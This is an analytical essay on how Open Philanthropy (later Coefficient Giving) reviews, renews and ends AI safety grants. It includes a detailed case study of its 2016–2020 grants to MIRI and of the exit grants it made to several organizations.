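One period without a breakthrough barely changes the investigator's view, and even three such periods are weaker evidence than one set of missed milestones. The hits-based reply is therefore a good reason to forgive a failed long shot, but it does little to excuse a group that can't hire or finish its studies. The investigator can find these problems on a short call by asking for specifics, if the grantee answers honestly, but is less likely to find out that a study finished on time was badly done.

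Perhaps only a few colleagues look at the same evidence. Toner's *Our Grantmaking So Far* describes a rule from 2017 that let program officers do up to half of their grantmaking without persuading senior staff that it was a good idea. For most of that half, senior staff still had to be able to imagine agreeing if they knew more. The rule was meant to let experts make bets that are hard to defend to outsiders, but under it an expert who is too fond of a grantee may meet little resistance.

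The AI teams have little time for closer reviews. Peter Favaloro, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants, has acknowledged that a lack of staff had limited these grants too much, though Favaloro also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. According to the 2026 hiring appeal, with one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars would usually go unspent for another year. If so, funding a mediocre group doesn't necessarily take money from a better one. Zabel also thought that grantmakers spend too long on borderline cases, where by definition the decision matters little.

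A grant that looks borderline after a 30-minute call may turn out to be much better or worse after a proper review. Zabel estimated that the best tenth of the team's grants did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth, so telling them apart is valuable. A weak group also employs people who might do more elsewhere. And a mistake about a $50 million renewal costs far more than one about a $500,000 renewal.

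Coefficient Giving doesn't publish how often it refuses a renewal, so outsiders can't tell how many weak groups it keeps funding. It could find out by reviewing a random sample of grants, which wouldn't slow down most of them. The technical team made more than 200 grants in 2025. Reviewing every one for 20 hours would take over 4,000 hours, roughly what two people work in a year, while reviewing one in ten would take about 400. If someone other than the original investigator did the reviews, the team would learn roughly how often its light check-ins miss a serious problem.

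## Funding decisions on one grantee: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute from 2016

In 2016, Open Philanthropy explained a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in enough detail for outsiders to check its reasoning, which it rarely did for AI grants. MIRI, a nonprofit, spent years on mathematical research aimed at making very advanced AI safe. It now mainly tries to persuade governments and the public to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

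Between 2016 and 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended four general support grants to MIRI, worth $14.6 million in total. It decided the type and length of its support, its share of MIRI's funding, and whether to renew together, and its published reasons became shorter as the grants grew.

### The reviews in 2016

MIRI worked outside mainstream academia, and few people were clearly qualified to judge its research. Open Philanthropy therefore asked MIRI for five of its best papers or results from the previous 18 months. It wanted the selection to favor newer staff because it was trying to work out what one more hire would add.

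Four of the five papers dealt with "logical uncertainty", the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. For instance, a computer that hasn't yet calculated the trillionth digit of pi might reasonably give each possible digit a 10% chance. The other paper was about how a system could reason reliably about computations similar to its own.

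Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors read each of the four pieces that MIRI had written up. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. MIRI had not yet written up its newest result, a method called logical induction for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time, and wanted to keep it confidential. Only Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI, and Paul Christiano, one of the advisors, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

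Reviewers mostly found the work difficult but unimpressive, though one paper impressed its outside reviewer and another got very mixed reviews. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisors also doubted that the work was relevant, and strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, produced transformative AI within 20 years, which looks much more likely now than it did in 2016.

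MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without long discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, the poor reviews were only weak evidence against the research, but Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative for judging the work. MIRI (2016) called the criticisms generally reasonable, but still valued two of the papers more than the reviewers did because those papers had led directly to logical induction.

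### Why $500,000

MIRI was spending about $2 million a year. Another $1.5 million a year would have let it grow as fast as it could and hire four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy would probably have committed that amount for two years, but it gave $500,000 for one year instead, mainly because it had doubts about the research.

Open Philanthropy thought it could defend any figure between zero and $1.5 million a year. It chose the amount it felt would most accurately signal its view that MIRI had substantial value but didn't deserve an endorsement strong enough to meet all its needs. This was similar to what it expected to give good, but not the very best, academic groups. Signals matter when other donors are watching, but an amount chosen this way isn't tied to any particular hire or project.

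Part of the grant was a "participation grant", which GiveWell used to compensate nonprofits for taking part in its evaluations. MIRI's senior staff had put in several times as much work as nonprofits typically did for such a grant, and Open Philanthropy expected to ask for more of their time. Open Philanthropy didn't specify how much of the grant was for participation, but said that participation alone would not have justified the full $500,000. Paying for participation seems fair, since a demanding review could otherwise leave a small group worse off than if it had never applied.

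Most of the other reasons had little to do with the papers. MIRI had been writing about how to give AI the right values since at least 2001, when very few others were. It had helped other researchers and groups get started, and had just begun a second research agenda based on machine learning. Christiano, who had thought about these problems longer than the other advisors, also tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

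These reasons fit an unrestricted grant because most of them concern MIRI as a whole. Open Philanthropy could have restricted the $500,000 to the machine learning agenda, but that might not have changed much. MIRI's total budget was about $2.5 million, so the restriction would have affected its spending only if it had wanted to spend less than 20 percent on that agenda, and it already planned to give the agenda a significant share of its time.

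Open Philanthropy also said what it would want to see later. After one year there was a strong chance of renewal, because its main questions would take longer to answer and steady support would help MIRI plan. After two years it expected to do a deeper reassessment, and would probably need at least one of the following in order to renew:

- a stronger case for the relevance of the existing research, and one that was easier to evaluate
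- impressive results from the machine learning agenda
- new positive impact of some other kind

In the same document, Open Philanthropy also set a stricter test, writing that it was unlikely to keep renewing two or three years later unless it saw a stronger case that MIRI's research was valuable. If MIRI had started an excellent training program while its research stayed the same, it would have met the third condition in the list but failed this test.

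### The increase in 2017

In October 2017, 13 months after MIRI announced the first grant and before the two-year reassessment, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years. This came to $1.25 million a year, still below the $1.5 million a year it had declined to give in 2016, but the total was larger than the $3 million that two years at the higher rate would have cost.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives two main reasons, one of which was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with those qualifications nearly as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work.

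The other reason, unrelated to MIRI's progress, was that Open Philanthropy had made several more AI grants since 2016, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement. When a funder sets the size of a grant partly as a signal, the grantee can get more money later because the funder has started to support other groups too.

Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), $1.25 million was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020, and the increase depended on whether MIRI could raise the other half. Open Philanthropy would consider giving more if MIRI could use the money well and raised enough elsewhere to keep Open Philanthropy's share at or below half.

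MIRI also quoted a blog post from that March in which Open Philanthropy said it typically avoided providing more than half of an organization's funding. Donors who believed in a 50 percent limit had better grounds than Karnofsky's 2021 account suggests, although "typically" allowed for exceptions.

### Whether one review was enough

Open Philanthropy gave great weight to one enthusiastic review of MIRI's research, though most of its advisors were still unconvinced. It said it wouldn't generally make a comparable grant to a lab on the strength of one review alone. It also considered the case it had made in 2016, which included MIRI's thoughtfulness, unusual perspective and long history in the area. The balance of its advisors' opinions still left it skeptical of the research, but it thought there was now a much more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be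 extremely valuable".

An example with invented numbers shows how both views can be reasonable. Suppose the funder starts with a 5% chance that the research is extremely valuable. Each reviewer has a 20% chance of being impressed if the research is that valuable, and a 10% chance if it isn't.

| What the funder learns | Chance that the research is extremely valuable |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% |
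| One reviewer is unimpressed | 4.5% |
| One reviewer is impressed | 9.5% |
| One reviewer is impressed and four are not | 6% |

One good review nearly doubles the chance of a very large success, and therefore the expected value of the grant, although the research will still probably fail. A bad review changes little, because even excellent work would usually get one. MIRI had predicted roughly this situation.

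The last row shows the main problem with the argument. Four unimpressed reviewers would cancel most of the effect of the good review, and Open Philanthropy didn't say how many people it had asked about logical induction. The poor reviews from 2016 don't resolve this question, because those academics had read different papers. The new reviewer also already cared about AI safety, which probably made them a better judge of the work's relevance, but perhaps also a more generous one.

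The review was a decent reason for a larger yearly grant but a weaker reason to commit for three years. Open Philanthropy could have given $1.25 million for one year and asked a few more experts to read the same result, which would have cost a tiny fraction of the grant. However, Open Philanthropy had said in 2016 that its main questions would take a long time to answer, and a three-year grant made it easier for MIRI to hire.

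### The committee's grants

The next two decisions came from the committee whose members' votes Open Philanthropy averaged.

| Date | Amount | Term | Who decided | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Mainly Nick Beckstead, Daniel Dewey and Holden Karnofsky | Doubts about the research, outweighed by uncertainty and MIRI's other contributions |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | Beckstead investigated | One very positive review, and less worry about the signal |
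| February 2019 | $2,652,500, including an increase in November | 2 years | Committee | Similar pros and cons to before, with the amount set by the committee |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Committee | The same as in 2019 |

The 2019 grant was originally $2,112,500, according to MIRI (2019). Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* describes it as a supplement to the 2017 grant, which still had a payment to come. It lists planned activities such as alignment research, workshops and internships, but gives no reason for the $540,000 that Open Philanthropy added in November.

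Even before that increase, the new grant raised Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI from $1.4 million in 2018 to about $2.3 million in 2019. The 2018 figure included a restricted grant of $150,000 for stipends to help programmers and other technical people move into AI safety.

The funder probably added the supplement because MIRI had outgrown the 2017 grant. MIRI spent at least $5.4 million in 2019, so $1.25 million would have covered less than a quarter of its budget. In 2017 the funder had said it might give more if this happened, but the 2019 entry doesn't mention it.

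According to MIRI, Open Philanthropy paid the 2017 grant in three yearly instalments and split the original 2019 grant between two years. MIRI counted on a minimum of about $1.06 million for 2020, though it had no promise of anything beyond that.

The 2020 grant was the largest MIRI had received. MIRI (2020) calculated that, together with the second half of the 2019 grant, it would provide $4.38 million a year for two years, or roughly 60 percent of MIRI's expected budget. This was more than the half that Open Philanthropy had aimed to provide in 2017. Open Philanthropy wrote only a few sentences about the grant and didn't explain why it had exceeded that share.

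Good Ventures, the usual source, supplied only part of the money. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* records $6,243,750. The remaining $1.46 million was supposed to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, through a new partnership with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy later decided not to go ahead with the partnership, but other funders supplied the money, so MIRI still received the full amount. MIRI had also predicted a $600,000 grant from another funder, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, but received half that, which shows the risk of budgeting for a grant before the funder has decided.

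### What became of the 2016 conditions

The one-year condition was easy to meet, since Open Philanthropy had nearly promised a renewal. MIRI received two and a half times as much money per year, for three years.

The early renewal replaced the deeper reassessment planned for after two years. When that reassessment was due, in autumn 2018, MIRI's three-year grant still had two years to run. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published a reassessment then or later, though it may have done one privately.

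Open Philanthropy based its 2017 decision on something close to the first of the three possible grounds for renewal, a stronger case for the existing research. The favorable review made the quality of the work easier to judge, but it isn't clear that it helped as much in judging relevance, which the advisors doubted more. The 2017 entry contains no results from the machine learning agenda and no evidence of other new impact.

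Open Philanthropy didn't say in its 2019 and 2020 entries whether MIRI had met any of the conditions. It referred readers to the arguments in earlier write-ups, which it had also used to justify a grant of $500,000, and said that the committee set the amount. It didn't explain what led the committee to choose $7.7 million and support MIRI at about three and a half times the yearly rate of 2017. Part of the reason may be that MIRI was much bigger by then. Open Philanthropy may also have worried even less about sending the wrong signal because its other AI grants had grown.

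Outsiders also had less research to judge. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee wrote that the institute had decided years earlier to keep its research private by default, for fear of speeding up progress toward superintelligence. Giving a personal opinion, the employee called the earlier mathematical research a clear success, but thought that a big research project in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing, though it had been the right bet. If that is correct, Open Philanthropy's largest grant to MIRI paid for part of a project that failed. Readers could more easily judge whether the grant was still a reasonable bet if the committee had published what it expected.

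### MIRI after 2020

A two-year term starting in February 2020 would have ended in February 2022, the month Open Philanthropy closed the committee. MIRI's main funding updates from 2021 to 2025 mention no further grant from Open Philanthropy, and neither organization seems to have announced a decision to end support, an exit grant or a rejected application. Open Philanthropy sent $50,000 through MIRI in November 2020, but Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)* shows that the money was for AI Impacts, a group that studies strategic questions about AI.

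MIRI didn't urgently need a renewal. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced two gifts in May 2021 totalling almost $20 million, more than all its general support from Open Philanthropy. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave about $4.4 million. An anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave $15.6 million, of which MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million a year until 2025, when the last $5.6 million became available. MIRI already held the money, but the limit spread the gift over five years, much as instalments would.

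MIRI also began to cut back its alignment research in late 2020. According to MIRI (2024), the organization concluded that this research was going far too slowly to prevent a disaster, and in 2023 it began to move into public communication and policy. It needed no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025 because of the gifts of 2020 and 2021, lower spending and good investment returns.

The change of strategy made MIRI's future funding harder to predict, because MIRI didn't know how many of the donors who had funded its mathematics would also fund a campaign to halt the development of superintelligence. Open Philanthropy's 2016 assessment gave grounds for guessing either that it would favor the campaign or that it wouldn't. Open Philanthropy had praised MIRI for drawing early attention to the problem of AI values, but complained that MIRI's undiplomatic style made mainstream researchers more dismissive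 of it.

By the end of 2025, MIRI's reserves were running down. It expected to have $10 million left and wanted $16 million, enough for two years, so it set out to raise $6 million (MIRI, 2025). Partly because of money, it was unsure whether it could hire one or two more people for its communications team or many more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match the first $1.6 million in donations and would pay only the amount matched.

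MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, enough to secure the full match and bring the total to $3.4 million. But more than 70 percent of the donors' money arrived on or after 25 December, so MIRI couldn't be sure of the match for most of the month. Returning donors gave 62 percent of the money, which suggests that many of MIRI's past supporters accepted the new strategy.

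Two much larger gifts followed in early 2026, $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz. MIRI said the new donations had roughly tripled its reserves. The last row of the table is an estimate based on that statement and the sizes of the gifts.

| Date | Yearly spending, actual or expected | Reserves | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, before the first grant | About $2 million | About $2.5 million | 15 months |
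| End of 2024 | $6.5–7 million | $16 million | Just over 2 years |
| End of 2025, before the fundraiser's proceeds | $8 million | $10 million | 15 months |
| 2026, after the new gifts | $8 million | $26–30 million | More than 3 years |

Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's fortune had also paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI. The new gift was larger than any of those grants, but MIRI credited it to Moskovitz personally and didn't mention Coefficient Giving. MIRI also didn't mention a term, restrictions or conditions for further support. Whether Coefficient Giving advised on the gift isn't public, so the gift shouldn't be counted as a renewal of the grants that ended around 2022.

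## Ending support: exit grants and other endings

MIRI doesn't seem to have received an exit grant when Open Philanthropy stopped supporting it, but several other groups did. Such a grant is a slightly odd use of charitable money, since the funder could give the same sum to a group it still wants to support.

### Why a funder pays to leave

GiveWell gave two reasons for exit grants in November 2015, in the post that set out the 50 percent split. A funder that leaves abruptly can undermine organizations by causing them to plan badly, and organizations may then hesitate to work with it. GiveWell expected to recommend exit grants in many but certainly not all cases.

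The first reason applies even to groups that never lose their funding. If a funder often leaves without warning, all its grantees have to prepare for that, perhaps by hiring contractors instead of employees or by saving money they could have spent on research. Grantees that can count on an exit grant have less need for these precautions.

The second reason looks weaker in AI safety, because a group that disliked Coefficient Giving's habits would have few other funders to turn to. But the people who run these groups have more options, and a researcher deciding whether to start a safety group or join an AI company may well ask what happened to the last few groups that lost their funding.

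GiveWell also wanted to count likely exit costs from the beginning, both in choosing the size of a grant and in deciding how much of the year's budget it would use up. In 2015 that budget was 5 percent of Good Ventures' available capital, and GiveWell checked that its recommendations would fit within it even with possible exit grants included. For a single grant, the calculation is:

**Expected cost = first grant + (chance of an exit grant × size of the exit grant)**

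Suppose a funder offers a group $2 million over two years. If there is a 30% chance that it will also pay a six-month exit grant of $500,000, the expected cost is $2.15 million. For a riskier group, with a 60% chance of a full year's exit grant of $1 million, the expected cost is $2.6 million. This is a reason to start an untested group at a modest yearly rate, since the exit grant will probably be proportional to that rate. There is no public information on whether the AI teams still make this calculation.

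### The exit grants on record

Open Philanthropy made at least five "exit grants" for AI work or for building the field around it. They totaled about $4.2 million, a tiny part of its spending in these areas.

| Recipient | Date | Exit grant | Period | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | October 2023 | $1,866,559 | About one year | General support |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 2023 | $370,000 | Two years | Work other than its forum and new projects |
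| Foundation for American Innovation | July 2024 | $423,500 | Not stated | AI policy research and advocacy |
| FABRIC | 2024 or later | $582,000 | About one year | General support |
| Non-Trivial | April 2025 | $916,374 | Two years | An online fellowship and scholarship program |

None of the public entries gives a reason for the exit. Outside AI, Open Philanthropy also recommended a two-year exit grant of $69,900 to Crate Free USA, which campaigns against the use of small crates for pregnant pigs.

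The largest of the five went to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research, field-building and advocacy. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* describes it as about a year of operational support, given six months after the previous grant. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $5,160,000 in November 2022, and Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile based on US tax filings, shows two payments from Good Ventures in 2023 that total $9,185,729. If one of these was the November grant, the other was about $4 million, more than twice the size of the exit grant, and was presumably the April 2023 grant.

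The $1.9 million also looks small next to the center's income. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS) — Total Funding Raised* lists revenue of $6.7 million in 2022, $16.1 million in 2023 and $10.2 million in 2024, based on the center's tax filings. Unless the center was spending far less than it raised, the grant can't have paid for a full year of its work. "Operational support" may have meant only its core costs.

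The center seems to have coped well. Longterm Wiki puts Open Philanthropy's support in 2022 and 2023 at about $10.6 million, which leaves $12.2 million from other sources, or roughly $6 million a year. In 2024, income from other sources was about $8.3 million, if the center received the exit grant that year. These figures are rough because a filing can count a grant in a different year from when the money arrives. Later donors included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave about $3.8 million in 2024 and 2025.

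The center might have survived without the exit grant, since it could raise $8 million from others. The grant may have let it avoid rushed cuts, but the tax figures don't show whether it did.

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, an online forum with a lot of discussion of AI safety, lost only part of its support at first. In 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,590,000 for the forum and exploratory work on new projects, and the $370,000 exit grant for everything else, both over two years. Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure* lists $4.5 million for the previous two years, but the site marks that entry as having failed a source check. If the figure is right, yearly support fell by about a third, from $2.25 million to $1.48 million.

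A partial exit is useful when the funder likes one program and not another. But if Lightcone could move its other income between programs, the split between the two grants may have mattered less to it than the drop in their total. Its head, Oliver Habryka, has said that it later lost all of Good Ventures' support. Lightcone then asked individual donors for about $2 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*.

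FABRIC and Non-Trivial both work with talented young people, FABRIC through camps organized from Czechia and Non-Trivial online. Open Philanthropy lists earlier grants to FABRIC that include $1,436,000 in general support and $500,000 for camps, each over two years. FABRIC's one-year exit grant was about 80 percent of its earlier yearly general support, or about 60 percent of the yearly total from both grants if they ran at the same time.

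Non-Trivial's exit grant covered a longer period but replaced less of its earlier annual funding. Open Philanthropy gave it about $1,005,000 in general support in July 2022, then $315,894 in May 2023 and about $1,264,691 that October, both for its fellowship. These grants averaged roughly $940,000 a year from July 2022 until the exit grant in April 2025. Good Ventures' *Non-Trivial — Exit Grant* provides $916,374 over two years, about as much as Non-Trivial had been receiving in one.

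FABRIC could carry on almost as before for a year, but then had to replace nearly all the money at once. Non-Trivial had to find other money or make cuts from the start, though it had longer to do so. If the funder pays the whole sum upfront and sets no spending schedule, the stated period matters less, because the group can spend the money at its own pace.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a US technology think tank, received its exit grant about a year after receiving support in June 2023. Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation — Exit Grant* calls the money operational support but limits it to policy work intended to improve AI safety. That limit makes sense if the funder had supported only the think tank's AI work. General support is usually better for a small group that is losing most of its income, because severance pay and a fundraiser's salary are hard to describe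 as research.

### How much is enough

Suppose an organization spends $3 million a year, and $2 million of that comes from one funder. It has $1.5 million in reserves, enough for six months of spending. The funder decides to end its support and offers an exit grant of either $1 million, equal to six months of its former support, or $2 million, equal to twelve.

The other $1 million a year is still coming in, so the organization is short by $2 million a year, or about $167,000 a month. The time it has is:

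**Months of money left = (reserves + exit grant) ÷ (monthly spending − other monthly income)**

| Exit grant | If spending stays the same | If the group cuts spending by a quarter at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 14 months |
| Six months of support | 15 months | 24 months |
| Twelve months of support | 21 months | 34 months |

These figures count the months until the organization runs out of money, but it would need to act before then. If the board reserves $750,000 for severance and the lease, every figure in the middle column falls by four and a half months. With no exit grant, the organization would have less than five months to find new donors or start closing.

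If other funders take about four months to investigate and pay a grant, as Coefficient Giving can, five months gives the group time for only one attempt to replace the funding. If new donors give $300,000 a year each, it needs seven of them to replace $2 million. The six-month exit grant gives it ten and a half months to find them, and the twelve-month grant gives it sixteen and a half. I would be uncomfortable with the six-month grant for a group that depends this heavily on one funder, unless it could shrink without much damage.

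Cutting spending promptly helps more than a bigger grant. A group that takes the six-month grant and immediately cuts its spending by a quarter has enough money for 24 months, compared with 21 months for one that takes the twelve-month grant and keeps its spending the same. Some good people lose their jobs in the cuts, but a smaller organization also needs less new money to survive.

This is why notice is valuable. If the funder gives the group notice six months before its current grant runs out, and the group makes the same cut then, it saves $375,000 before the shortfall begins. That pays for more than three extra months, at no cost to the funder. The main danger is that staff hear the news and leave early.

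Basing the exit grant on former support, rather than on a group's reserves, avoids penalizing groups that saved. If a funder instead gave each group enough to cover 15 months of operating costs, counting its reserves, the organization in the example would get $1 million and one that had saved nothing would get $2.5 million. Grantees would soon have less reason to save. However, a grant based on former support leaves a group without reserves in more danger.

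The funder's share of the budget matters more than the budget's size. If this funder had supplied only $300,000 of the $3 million, the shortfall would be $25,000 a month. The reserves alone would cover that for five years, so the grantee would have little need for an exit grant.

### Grants that simply end

Many grants end without an exit grant because nobody expected them to continue. For example, Open Philanthropy once recommended $145,833 to support one person's career change, which is a one-time need. A grant to a university team to build a benchmark is much the same once the benchmark is finished.

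A lapse is harder on a group that has received several renewals and hired permanent staff because of them. The agreement stated an end date, but the earlier renewals gave the group good reason to expect another. If the funder already doubts that it will renew, it can say so when it makes the grant. The group then has the whole term to prepare and may not need a separate exit grant.

### Passing the work to someone else

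Open Philanthropy sometimes stops funding a kind of work because another organization can manage it better. In July 2025 its capacity building team closed its program for university groups and passed the funding of most AI safety groups to Kairos, an AI safety field-building organization. The team still thought that student groups and their organizers were doing extremely impactful work, but it believed they did better with more active support, which Kairos was in a better position to give.

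*Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced the replacement, which combined Open Philanthropy's fellowship for organizers with Kairos's own support program. Student groups could now get money and mentorship from one place, but they had to convince a new set of people, who might judge them differently. If Kairos relies on Coefficient Giving, the groups still depend indirectly on the same funder.

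An earlier transfer shows that recipients can lose money even when the funder's opinion of them hasn't changed. In 2024 the team decided to hand funding of effective altruism student groups back to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had funded them before 2022. The team also stopped paying undergraduates for part-time organizing, including in AI safety groups. These stipends had typically been $21–27 an hour in the United States. The team thought the stipends did some good, but they were unusual for student clubs and organizers had to keep defending them.

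When Open Philanthropy separated from EA Funds, which runs several funds that make mostly small grants, it offered to match donations instead of making a fixed grant. Two of the funds, the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, had received a substantial part of their money from Open Philanthropy, and their chairs also worked there. In 2023 both sides agreed to separate. EA Funds announced that the chairs would step down and that Open Philanthropy would add $2 for every $1 that others gave over six months, up to $3.5 million for each fund.

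To get the full amount, a fund had to raise $1.75 million. This was an ambitious target, since EA Funds expected donors to give about $720,000 to the first fund and $402,000 to the second over the six months without a special effort. By 21 December, with more than a month left, the Long-Term Future Fund had reached its matching limit. The Infrastructure Fund had earned $1.3 million in matching money, which implies about $650,000 in donations, and EA Funds didn't expect it to reach the limit.

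Both funds therefore beat the forecast. The match probably helped, although a public warning about a funding gap might have brought in donations on its own. But a match, unlike a fixed exit grant, doesn't guarantee a group a known sum, and it gives the least to the group that has the most trouble finding donors. The Infrastructure Fund had estimated that it needed $800,000 a month, or $4.8 million over the six months. A full match would have covered that, but by late December the matched donations and the match together came to only about $1.95 million.

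Claire Zabel said that the match was meant to strengthen the judgment of donors outside Open Philanthropy and that people shouldn't necessarily read it as a strong endorsement. Open Philanthropy refused to match the largest donors because that might only have replaced one dominant funder with another. These rules fit the goal of independence well, but they would be much less suitable for a research group with two or three possible donors, which may need the kind of large gift that the match excluded.

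### When the main donor leaves an area

Grantees can also lose their funding because the donor no longer wants to fund that kind of work. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5 percent of its yearly giving and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. It had expanded quickly into many new areas, and each took more of its leaders' time and energy than it had planned. It wanted to concentrate on work its leaders felt more committed to.

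Good Ventures stressed that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made this decision, and that the decision didn't reflect the value of the grantees' work. It accepted that it was very likely giving up good opportunities and hoped other donors would fund some of them. It had already told the grantees directly affected. Open Philanthropy apologized to them for the unpleasant surprise and for not having foreseen it.

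This kind of ending is particularly hard for a grantee to prepare for. A group can guess from its own results how a renewal will go, but it can't observe how much attention two donors have to spare. It seems the investigator can't either, since Open Philanthropy was also surprised.

Leaving a whole area also affects many similar groups at once. If five research groups lose their funding in the same month, they all approach the same few donors who care about their subject, while a group that lost its funding alone would have less competition. US law generally makes large employers give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, which makes sense partly because many people with the same skills will be looking for work at the same time. By the same logic, a funder that leaves a whole area should give more notice and larger exit grants than one that drops a single group.

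Other donors filled some of the gaps. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, lost support for its work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. The Navigation Fund committed to pay for Rethink Priorities' insect welfare work through 2026, but some of the organization's other projects were left without secure funding.

By October 2025 Good Ventures had partly reversed the withdrawal. It was again willing to consider grants for research on whether digital minds might deserve moral concern, and for a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work. That is good news for anyone starting out in these areas now, but a team that had broken up in the meantime would have to be rebuilt.

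### What outsiders can infer

Late in 2024 Luke Muehlhauser, of the AI governance team, warned that people could not tell from a refusal why Open Philanthropy had declined to fund someone, and that most of the guesses he had come across were wrong. Very often, he said, the team thought the work was good or important, but another funder was better placed to support it or the team had other priorities that quarter.

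What Good Ventures published doesn't show why the Foundation for American Innovation received an exit grant. The donor's preferences may explain it. The think tank is right of center, and Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had not considered itself the right funder for some right-of-center AI policy advocacy. The grant also came in the year Good Ventures cut back. But Open Philanthropy may instead have been unimpressed by the think tank's results, or thought that it could find money elsewhere.

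Still, losing funding is some evidence that a group's work is weak, especially if the funder knows the group well. Suppose 20 of a funder's 100 grantees are doing weak work. The funder drops 10 of them, along with 12 of the other 80 for unrelated reasons. About 45 percent of the dropped groups (10 of 22) are then weak. An outsider who knows only that a group lost its funding should doubt its work more than before, but still think it is probably fine.

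But other donors may not be so careful. A small donor who sees "exit grant" in a database could assume that the experts have found something wrong and give elsewhere, just when the group most needs new supporters. Silence also hurts the group if the funder doesn't tell its director why the money stopped, because the director then can't fix the problem. People who are choosing what to work on also need to know if the largest funder has closed an area. Good Ventures didn't name the areas it was leaving in its 2024 announcement, which made it harder for other donors to find the gaps it hoped they would fill.

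The funder has decent reasons not to explain publicly why it ended support. Its doubts may rest on confidential conversations, and a published criticism could do a small group far more damage than an unexplained exit. If it did explain, staff would also spend time arguing about groups they no longer fund.

Open Philanthropy made clear that it still valued student groups when it passed them to Kairos, and Good Ventures did the same for the grantees it stopped supporting in 2024. The five exit grants in the table came with no such reassurance. The more often a funder explains an ending only when the reason is flattering, the worse the other grantees look, even if the staff who wrote their entries just didn't think to include a reason.

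A donor considering one of these groups can learn more by asking whether Coefficient Giving still recommends it to other donors than by reading the public record. In 2024 Muehlhauser reported that Open Philanthropy had, within a year, helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors toward work on catastrophic risks, some of it to organizations that Good Ventures had recently stopped supporting. A recommendation is good evidence that the funder still values a group's work, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the staff may not know of an interested donor.
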